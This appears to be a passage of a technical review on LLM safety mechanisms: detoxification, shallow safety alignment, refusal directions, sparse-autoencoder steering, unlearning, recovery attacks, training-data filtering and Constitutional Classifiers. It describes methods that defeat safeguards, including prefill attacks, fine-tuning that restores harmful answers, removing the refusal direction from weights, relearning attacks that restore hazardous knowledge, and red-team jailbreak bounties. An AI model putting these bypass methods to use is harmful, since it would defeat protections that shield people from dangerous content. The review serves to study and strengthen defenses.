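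The last row of the table shows a run-time method based on these findings. It changes the activations of 55% of the neurons by about 1% each, pushing them away from toxicity, and needs no new weights or preference pairs. It equaled or beat DPO on all four models, although a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia text was 6% to 11% lower than with DPO. Steering with the probe's direction did worse than DPO every time. This may be due more to the probe than to steering, since probe weights also made a poor steering direction in the ITI experiments. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO itself acts like a steering vector that changes a model's behavior but not its beliefs.

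The later work supports Lee and colleagues' main point, since the value vectors before and after DPO again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. But its findings also mean that monitoring a few toxic neurons would tell us little about whether DPO's effect is still intact. Yang and colleagues suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring toxicity back. They didn't test this, and an effect spread over so many neurons might equally survive damage to a few of them.

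Their analysis also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, most neurons no longer fit clearly into one group, because a neuron could reduce toxicity along one direction and increase it along another.

### Safety training and the first words of an answer

Safety training also affects the start of an answer much more than the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave chat models and their base versions the same harmful answers and compared the predicted probabilities token by token. The probabilities differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment.

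A base model can seem safe if its answer starts with the right words. Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answer with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin a sentence that way rarely go on to give the requested instructions.

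Suppose a harmful answer's first token has probability 0.5, and the rest of the answer has probability 0.2 once that token is in place. Training that lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, makes the whole answer 500 times less likely. But if someone gets the model past the first token, it still produces the rest with probability 0.2.

Some services and all open models let the user write the beginning of the model's answer. Attacks that use this to prefill a harmful opening succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat 42.1% of the time with five harmful tokens and 57.0% with 40. These rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5% after Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for adversarial text, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, and answer quality dropped only slightly.

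In another test, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat from 1.5% to 88.9%. With a strong penalty on changes to the first five output tokens, the rate rose to only 4.6%. This is good evidence that much of the effect of safety training is on those tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training mainly affects the first tokens of a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, p may be 0.01, so 1 − p is 0.99. Once the refusal is under way, the base model can already continue it, so p may be 0.99 and 1 − p only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues derive a similar result for DPO. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of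 Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to gradients that concentrate on early tokens.

The theorem assumes that later tokens are almost certain. But Lyu and colleagues themselves measured probabilities closer to 0.5 in two Llama models, which would halve the push without eliminating it. That fits *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), in which standard DPO still made unsafe tokens less likely at positions 20 to 100. Presenting the training pairs in stages made this suppression 2.7 times as strong, so how shallow DPO is depends partly on how developers run it.

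Training for greater depth helps only partly. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers. On AdvBench, the ordinary chat model refused to continue 0.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a version trained with Qi and colleagues' method. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful fragment in the middle of a long refusal can also make the rest of the answer harmful. *ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts that training will concentrate its effect in a few places and moves that effect to a written assessment of the request, which the model completes before answering.

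Guided decoding, which acts at every token, doesn't have this particular weakness.

### The refusal direction

Refusal also appears to depend on a single direction in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this direction by computing the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Projecting it out at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

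Permanently removing the direction from the weights did little other damage. In the largest model of each of five families, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test that includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Refusal training had evidently done very little to reduce the models' ability to answer harmful requests.

One result suggests that a model can refuse without the direction. After it was removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests, but only 22.6% when its standard safety instructions were in the prompt. Qwen models showed no such difference. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what the direction represents. It could be harm or danger, with refusal as a consequence.

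Later studies dispute the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that control refusal independently, meaning that removing one barely affects how the model represents another. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

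Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. The steering strength may partly explain this similarity, since refusal rates were close to their maximum in many runs. Removing directions revealed clearer differences between the categories. Without the safety direction, models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals of every kind.

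One direction can be enough to switch off a model's safety refusals even though the model has other refusal directions. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces the effect of refusal steering mainly to the part of attention that determines what information gets copied forward. Different directions could have similar effects if they feed the same pathway.

Refusing a request and recognizing it as harmful also appear to be separate. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction might therefore catch attacks that the model fails to refuse.

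### Detoxification with sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concept that its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features, without labels. It is a small network trained to encode an activation h as a long list of numbers f and then rebuild it:

f = σ(W₁h + b₁)  
rebuilt h = W₂f + b₂

Training keeps most of the numbers in f at zero, so each activation uses only a few features. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction.

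In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) applied existing sparse autoencoders to GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. To find toxic features, they fed in a list of offensive words, noted which features responded and discarded the irrelevant features by hand. They then tried setting a toxic feature to zero, subtracting its direction from every token's activation, and subtracting it only when the feature was active. They compared these interventions with DPO, supervised fine-tuning, a prompt and two model-editing methods, ProFS and LM-Steer.

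Setting features to zero reduced toxicity less than DPO did on both models. Constant subtraction at high strength gave lower toxicity than any baseline, almost zero on GPT-2 and 0.11 on Gemma. These figures somewhat overstate the detoxification, because Goyal and colleagues tried the features one at a time and reported the one that worked best.

A language model judged the fluency of 250 outputs. On GPT-2, toxicity was lowest at steering strengths of 2.0 and above, but nearly all the text was incoherent from 1.5 upward, so the reduction in toxicity is worth very little. Gemma's text stayed about as fluent as it was without steering. The comparison didn't include text generated after DPO, so we can't tell from it whether Gemma wrote more fluently with steering than it would have after DPO.

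Even GPT-2's scores on seven standard benchmarks barely changed, dropping by at most about 6%. A model can evidently keep its benchmark scores while writing nonsense, so these scores can't replace reading the output.

Gemma's toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average with an autoencoder of 65,000 features than with one of 16,000, because the larger autoencoder split the general toxic feature into narrower ones. Subtracting a combination of these narrower features closed most of the gap.

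Goyal and colleagues also wanted the steered model to keep its knowledge of toxic language. They asked a steered chat version of Gemma about the history of a swearword and why racial slurs are harmful. It answered much as it had before steering, except that some of the offensive words came out censored or garbled. They judged the answers by reading them and didn't score them. They tested only the gentler steering, which acts only on tokens where a toxic feature is active, and not the constant steering behind many of the lowest toxicity scores.

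### What a probe can establish

Many of these findings start from a linear probe or a difference of means, but a direction that predicts a behavior may not help cause it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, therefore uses a probe only to select candidate neurons. It then patches each candidate and checks whether the model refuses less, compared with 300 control neurons. It also repeats the search to find backup neurons that take over when others are disabled. Backups make a weak patching effect harder to interpret, and they might mean that Yang and colleagues' 2.5% figure is too low.

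Zhang and colleagues found that models can fail to use information they contain. Partway through an answer, they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations at that marker. A linear probe on these activations could tell harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. Without the marker, the same models usually continued the harmful answer.

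The probe was considerably less accurate when it read the last word the model had written, so a researcher who looked only there would have underestimated how much the model represented. The marker may also cause the model to compute something new, although the earlier activations already contain all the information required.

A linear probe can also fail when the activations still contain the information needed to tell toxic text from harmless text. Suppose toxic texts have activations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. A straight line can classify at most three of the four points correctly, but a later layer can separate the two groups perfectly by multiplying the coordinates. A probe fitted to the original model can also fail on the detoxified one only because training rotated the representation,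 as in the circuit-breaker example.

Evidence about where refusal happens has similar limits. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that finding refusal in a few components doesn't show that all of a model's safety is just a filter added on top. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a fixed set of safety neurons doesn't simply switch refusal on and off.

A detoxified model still has to recognize insults to moderate comments or avoid writing them, so a probe that detects toxicity inside the model doesn't necessarily show that the treatment failed. In OLMo-1B, better detection of toxicity went with better steering. For hazardous knowledge, if a probe can recover supposedly forgotten facts that weren't in the probe's own training data, the treatment only hid them. If it can't, the facts may be gone or stored in a form the probe can't read.

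## Recovery experiments: can the removed capability be brought back?

A probe can miss knowledge that a model still has, so researchers also test removal by trying to restore the capability. Guided decoding and run-time steering don't need this test, because anyone with the weights can turn them off and immediately regain the full capability. Ren and colleagues therefore classify methods that offset a model's logits as suppression. They also classify RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations toward a random point, as suppression, even though it changes the weights.

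Methods that change the weights do need such tests, which differ in what they can establish.

### What each kind of test can separate

The most direct test is to fine-tune the treated model on text about the removed subject and see whether its scores on that subject rise. An attacker with the weights would probably do the same. However, a rise may only mean that the model is learning the subject again from the new text.

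Deeb and Roger retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others, so it can't have learned the tested facts from the retraining data. If the held-out facts come back, the retraining must have undone some general change that kept the model from answering. If they stay lost, the result is less clear, since a different attack might still recover them.

If the capability returns after retraining on unrelated, harmless data, that is equally good evidence that the model still had it, because the new text contains none of the removed material. This is a mild attack, so a model that withstands it can still regain the capability under a stronger one.

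Researchers can also undo an internal shift without any training. They run the original and the treated model on the removed material, take the difference between the two models' average activations in each layer, and project that direction out while the treated model runs. One direction per layer can hardly contain thousands of facts, so whatever comes back was still in the treated model's weights. The test is mainly diagnostic because it requires a copy of the original model, and an attacker who had one would simply use it.

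A model that never had the knowledge would make a good control. If it and the treated model train on the same text and the treated model improves faster, the difference comes from knowledge left in its weights. Few groups can afford this control because it requires training a second model from scratch.

Recovery experiments that hold back some facts for testing suit toxicity less well than knowledge. Researchers can't hold back insults in the same way, and a few rude sentences may make almost any model ruder. To measure recovery, we would need to know how much the same sentences change the untreated model.

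### REPO: making toxic and harmless text look alike inside the model

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (February 2026) describes REPO, a fine-tuning method designed to survive recovery attempts. The paper uses the same kind of data as the DPO study of GPT-2's toxic neurons. Each of 24,576 prompts has a harmless continuation, which the model wrote itself, and a toxic one made with PPLM. REPO trains the model to make the activations of the two continuations indistinguishable, whereas DPO changes how likely they are.

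It does this with a contest between the language model and a small classifier. The classifier reads the activation at a single token in the last layer and guesses whether the token comes from a toxic continuation. Training adjusts the language model to minimize

α × L_keep − (1 − α) × L_guess

L_keep is the average KL divergence between the original and new models' next-token probabilities on harmless text. L_guess is the classifier's error, which the classifier learns to reduce and the language model learns to increase. If erasure succeeds, the classifier can only guess, and its error on evenly mixed data is log 2, about 0.69.

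In the earlier two-dimensional example, where harmful text was at (3, 1) and harmless text at (1, 1), REPO would move the harmful text to (1, 1). The L_keep term holds the harmless text in place. Without it, training could defeat the classifier by making all the model's activations identical. The last layer's activations determine the logits, so if toxic and harmless continuations have the same activations there, they lead to the same next-token probabilities.

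On GPT-2 Small, REPO lowered average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.512 to 0.191, while perplexity stayed at about 28. Further training on the harmless continuations alone lowered toxicity only to 0.445 and raised perplexity to 46. REPO worked best with a two-layer classifier. With a linear one, toxicity fell only to 0.240, probably because a linear classifier doesn't detect some of the differences between toxic and harmless activations, so the language model doesn't learn to remove them.

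The researchers then compared activations before and after training. On a sample prompt, REPO's changes were concentrated in the later layers and at the toxic words, while DPO's were smaller and spread over many layers and tokens. REPO's precision depends on classifying each token separately. When the classifier was applied to averages over several tokens, the changes spread out and the balance between toxicity and fluency got worse. Across all the toxic prompts, REPO changed the responses of the neurons most aligned with toxicity much more than DPO did.

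REPO moved the weights further from their original values than DPO did, especially from the middle layers onward. But the key and value vectors of the 2,000 most toxic neurons still had cosine similarities close to 1 with the originals. The value vectors that promote swearwords, which DPO had left in place, therefore largely remain after REPO too. REPO erases differences between activations, but much of what the model uses to produce toxic text may still be in the weights.

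### How much toxicity comes back

The REPO paper tests three kinds of attack on models treated with five fine-tuning methods. The relearning attacks fine-tune the model on 10 toxic examples or on a set of harmless ones (1,000 according to the main text, 100 according to the appendix). Another attack undoes the internal shift, and the third uses an enhanced version of GCG, which searches for text that makes the treated model's activations resemble the original's. NPO is a variant of DPO that trains only on the rejected answers. The table gives average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, which was 0.513 for the untreated GPT-2 Medium and 0.486 for the untreated Gemma-2B.

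| Model and method | Before attack | 10 toxic examples | Harmless examples | Enhanced GCG | Shift undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 | 0.660 | 0.315 |
| GPT-2 Medium, NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.347 | 0.335 |
| GPT-2 Medium, RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 | 0.389 | 0.525 |
| GPT-2 Medium, circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 | 0.393 | 0.335 |
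| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.248 |
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 | 0.472 | 0.442 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Gemma-2B, circuit breakers | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.415 |

On GPT-2 Medium, training on ten toxic examples undid 46% of DPO's reduction in toxicity and 29% of REPO's. With circuit breakers, toxicity rose from 0.332 to 0.678. Recovery alone can't explain that rise, because the untreated model's toxicity was only 0.513. Some of the increase under the other methods may also be new learning. The experiment doesn't show how much, because it doesn't include an untreated model trained on the same ten examples.

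DPO was much harder to reverse on Gemma-2B than on GPT-2. The ten toxic examples undid only 25% of its effect, and enhanced GCG raised toxicity to 0.269, compared with 0.660 on GPT-2. How easily DPO can be reversed therefore depends heavily on the model. Harmless data weakened DPO on Gemma as much as the toxic examples did, but had very little effect on GPT-2.

Circuit breakers and NPO look stable on Gemma mainly because neither had reduced toxicity much, so the attacks had little to restore. Toxicity was still above 0.41 after either treatment.

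REPO withstood retraining and enhanced GCG best on both models. On GPT-2, undoing the internal shift brought REPO's toxicity to 0.308, almost the same as DPO's 0.315. This attack doesn't train the model, so about a third of the toxicity that REPO had apparently erased was still available in the weights. On Gemma, the same attack had almost no effect. These are small base models, and the developers tested REPO only on toxicity, so larger chat models might behave differently.

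### Hazardous knowledge returns after retraining

Researchers working on hazardous knowledge ran into this problem earlier. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that retraining recovered more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Jakub Łucki and colleagues) and a 2024 study by Shengyuan Hu and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other attacks. According to the REPO paper's account of this work, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples could restore the knowledge. Dang and colleagues' explanation for RMU is that it floods the activations with noise that obscures the model's access to the knowledge. Retraining would then only have to remove the noise.

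Xiao and colleagues looked for a more general explanation. They ran the text to be forgotten through Llama-3.1-8B and identified the directions along which its activations vary most. A few of these dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along them, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Changes along minor directions, where the activations vary little, are much harder to reverse. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that n retraining steps reverse is about

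1 − exp(−c σ² n)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction, 50 steps reverse more than 99% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same 50 steps reverse only 5%. By this formula, 5,000 steps would bring back the minor direction too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen reliably, because the training signals from different examples largely cancel along minor directions.

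They therefore subtract the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which forces training to work on the minor ones. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU) and add it to existing methods, including RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of the small networks in each layer perpendicular to their original values, much as circuit breakers do with activations. They also combine MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

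The tests use Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains a model on 80% of the forgotten questions and tests it on the other 20%. All figures are percentages, and random guessing would score 25% on WMDP.

| Method | Cyber: MMLU | Cyber: after unlearning | Cyber: after retraining | Biology: MMLU | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
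| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

After retraining, the RMU model regained 90% of the cybersecurity accuracy it had lost, even though RMU had lowered its MMLU score by 12 points. Adding MCU alone made little difference. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding MCU to it lowered the retrained scores by another 5.6 points in cybersecurity and 3.3 in biology. The full combination left biology accuracy at 26.4%, close to guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. This is the best evidence so far that training an existing model can do more than hide what it knows.

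The result is somewhat sensitive to how MCU is set up. The main biology experiment subtracts eight directions. Subtracting only two raised the score after retraining to 36.7%, worse than without MCU. Leaving out the average activation, which Xiao and colleagues treat as an extra direction, had a similar effect. They didn't test whether jailbreaks could bring the knowledge back.

Retraining could raise WMDP scores by teaching a test-taking trick that also works on the held-out questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Such a trick can't explain all of the recovery, because RMU did just as badly with the dates of historical events, where the length of an answer doesn't indicate whether it is correct. Accuracy on those questions fell from 68.4% to 33.0% after RMU and returned to 64.3% after retraining.

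### LOCUS: slower recovery from a smaller change

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) presents LOCUS, a method that aims to remove hazardous knowledge by changing only the parts of the model that use it. LOCUS pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps their activations in one component at a time. A component matters if inserting the harmless activation makes the correct hazardous answer less likely, or if the reverse swap makes it more likely. In Qwen3-8B, the top fifth of the components accounted for about 58% of the total effect.

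Within the selected components, LOCUS finds the directions that distinguish hazardous from harmless inputs. It removes the part of those directions not shared with general text. Further training then targets the remaining hazardous knowledge. This training changes only about 1% of the weights in those components and skips updates that would harm general ability.

On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on WMDP fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general ability. Gradient ascent across the whole model lowered accuracy to a similar 39.8%, but the model kept only 87.4% of its general ability. A score of 38.9% is still well above chance, so some hazardous knowledge was available before anyone tried to recover it.

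Das and Roy then fine-tuned the treated models on 100 biology examples that they had kept out of the test. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.8% before treatment. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on text the model should retain.

| Method | Before retraining | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
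| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| Changing activations | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

After 100 steps, the LOCUS model had regained 76% of the accuracy it had lost, and its score was still rising. The results on Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini were nearly the same. Das and Roy conclude that LOCUS delays recovery without preventing it, which seems right.

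The experiment also shows that a probe can be misleading. In the middle layers, a linear probe for the biology knowledge was right only about 31.5% of the time after LOCUS, compared with 67% to 68% after the other methods. Das and Roy present this as evidence of erasure inside the model. But most of the knowledge was probably still there in a form that the probe couldn't read, because a hundred examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to so many other questions.

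### When damage looks like forgetting

A low WMDP score can also mean that the treatment has badly damaged the whole model. A model that answers every question at random scores 25%, the same as one that has lost only the hazardous facts. It may also resist a relearning attack, because a short training run can't repair it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) point out in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* that similar forgetting scores can come from a targeted change, from hardly any change or from widespread damage. Their evaluation framework, TRIAGE, is meant to tell these apart.

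TRIAGE measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight, using the average squared gradient on a given kind of text. It then calculates how much unlearning has changed these sensitivities, as a percentage of their original size. It does this for the text the model should forget, for harmless text from the same field, and for general text from Wikipedia. The key quantity is

ρ = change on general text / larger of the changes on the other two kinds of text

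TRIAGE labels a treatment a no-op if none of the three changes reaches 1.5%. A treatment is globally destructive if ρ is at least 0.75 and the change on general text is above 1%, meaning the model has changed about as much everywhere as on the target. The remaining treatments are partially localized if the change is larger on the target text than on its harmless neighbors, and collateral dominant otherwise.

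On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed the sensitivities by 7.05% for hazardous text, 6.04% for neighboring text and 0.24% for Wikipedia. That gives a ρ of 0.03, so RMU counts as partially localized, but the difference between hazardous and neighboring text is within the measurement uncertainty. RMU also raised the model's perplexity on harmless biology and security text roughly a hundredfold but left it unchanged on Wikipedia text, so a developer who tested only on Wikipedia would miss this damage.

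The REPO paper reports the same result for toxicity. After RMU, GPT-2 Small often answered toxic prompts with gibberish, and its perplexity on toxic continuations rose from 18 to about 2,080. Gibberish gets a low toxicity score, but a model that produces it hasn't been detoxified in any useful sense.

Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods and found that the same method could fall into different classes on different models and benchmarks, so a class describes one particular result, not a method in general. They also stress that a large change in sensitivity doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. TRIAGE doesn't measure recovery, so developers would still need to run relearning attacks. Ataee and Triantafillou list other routes to recovery, including a single fine-tuning step and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

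### Behavior that returns around a steering edit

Steering edits written into the weights can also lose their effect during ordinary fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Philipp Glass and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%, then rose back to 61% after 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction collection.

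Only about one in a thousand training examples contained a refusal. The same training hardly raised the refusal rate of unedited models, so the return to 61% reflected a reversal of the edit's effect rather than a general increase in caution. On average, 31% of the effect survived, ranging from 56% on Llama-3-8B to none on SOLAR-10.7B.

The edit was still there after fine-tuning, and the strength of the suppressed direction in the weights had recovered by only about 1% on average. Fine-tuning changed the weights along this direction more than along random ones, but the change was almost at right angles to the pattern the edit had removed. The models had evidently learned another way to refuse. Glass and colleagues suspect that steering the fine-tuned models along the same direction again would no longer work, but they didn't test this.

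A second steering edit, which shortened the models' answers, survived supervised fine-tuning better than the first. The edit cut average length from 108 tokens to 61, and fine-tuning raised it only to 69, probably because the training data did little to encourage long answers. Both edits survived RLHF almost completely, but the RLHF run used different data, so this doesn't show that RLHF undoes less of an edit than supervised fine-tuning does.

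The behavior that came back in this study was a safe one. A harmful behavior that developers had steered the model away from might return the same way if the new training data contained a few examples of it, but that would need a separate test.

### Filtering the training data

All these methods are meant to remove something the model has already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues kept text about biological threats out of the training data. Their filter first counts suspicious keywords in each document. More than 91% of the documents contain fewer than two and pass. In the full version, a small classifier checks the rest, and the documents it flags are discarded. A stricter version discards all the documents that contain two or more keywords.

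*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtered to remove text about hazardous biology, and then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, including circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models, which had no hidden biology knowledge to recover. Any rise in their scores under attack came from learning the subject for the first time.

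This resistance is far greater than that of LOCUS, which lost most of its effect within 100 steps. The two attacks differed in data and settings, but those differences are too small to explain why one attack lasted a hundred times longer. Only the filtered models come close to the first section's definition of removal, which requires that no information about the missing facts can be recovered from the weights.

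Circuit breakers complement filtering because they can keep a model from using hazardous facts in the prompt, which filtering can't do. But an attacker who combined fine-tuning with a passage supplied in the prompt defeated every defense O'Brien and colleagues tested, including filtering and circuit breakers together.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting it to make the models even harder to retrain. It didn't help much, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions without teaching them the facts.

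### The cost of starting again

The filtering classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but filtering requires the developer to train the model from scratch. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens takes roughly 2.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which would take one A100 graphics processor more than two years even at its top speed. LOCUS took about 33 minutes on the same processor. Filtering adds little computation for a company that is about to train a new model anyway, but it is not a realistic option for a model that already exists.

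Distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), is a possible middle course. The student can't copy knowledge that the teacher holds in its weights but never shows in its outputs. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 proof of concept by Lee and colleagues that used distillation on filtered data to suppress capabilities robustly. The models had at most 500 million parameters and the attacks ran for up to 500 steps, so this is much weaker evidence than the filtering experiment. Distillation also takes far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, because a student that starts untrained has to learn every capability it is meant to have.

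In principle, the teacher could be a model under guided decoding or run-time steering. Its weights would still contain the harmful capability, but the student would learn only from the adjusted outputs. This would make the safeguard's effect lasting, provided almost no harmful output got through during the student's training.

The case for filtering seems to conflict with the OLMo-1B experiments, in which some toxic pretraining data made later steering and DPO more effective. This is partly because a model can refuse a question about a pathogen without knowing the answer, but it needs some idea of what an insult is to avoid insults. It also matters who holds the weights, because the OLMo-1B model with toxic pretraining data was more toxic than the clean one before steering or DPO, and someone who downloads such a model can leave out the steering. The effect of DPO would be part of the released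 weights, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether it survives retraining in those models.

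## What deployed systems show

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard* that companies that run their models as a service usually add further layers of defense to a model's own safety training. Fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse, and separate classifiers monitor the conversation and can cut an answer off. Anthropic has described its version in two papers, which include results from people it offered money to break the system.

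### Stopping an answer or reshaping it

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

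Guided decoding would continue the answer instead of stopping it. In the earlier three-token example, DExperts cut the harmful token's probability from 0.665 to 0.035 and shifted the difference to the two harmless tokens. A stopping classifier that detected the harmful token perfectly would leave all three probabilities unchanged, so the user would get no answer 66.5% of the time and the two harmless tokens 24.5% and 9.0% of the time.

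Stopping a response when a classifier flags it can't make the text less fluent, and the classifier has to judge only one text at each step, not every candidate token. The drawback is over-refusal, since each false alarm deprives the user of the rest of an answer. Stopping is therefore better suited to hazardous knowledge than to mild toxicity, where most users would prefer a politer reply to none.

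The two uses also call for different training. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider two answers that open with the same harmless passage, after which only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training pushes a classifier toward a 50% estimate on the shared opening. FUDGE wants an early warning of this kind, because a guide can start steering gently. A classifier that stopped answers on such a warning would block the harmless one too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training loss at token t by

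wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the classifier's logit for "harmful", averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is 1 in their experiments. If an answer had only two positions, with logits of −3 and 3, the first would get 0.25% of the weight. The classifier can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer is expensive.

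### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which content the system should allow and which it should block. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and the researchers translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them in known jailbreak styles to add variety. To cover a new danger, they edit the rules and train again.

In the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most harmful questions in a subject. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but nobody got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

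The prototype also refused far more often than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers to block information about chemical weapons and tested them automatically. The guarded system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Refusals in real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The long human test used the prototype rather than these classifiers, so the 2025 paper doesn't establish that one system both withstood such a test and had tolerable side effects.

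The 14% figure is still useful because few published results separate a commercial model's own defenses from those of the layer around it. It probably understates how well safety training works in ordinary use, since every prompt in the test was a jailbreak attempt.

Sharma and colleagues also found a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so the system could fail even when the classifier was right. The bug made one attacker's report look like a universal jailbreak.

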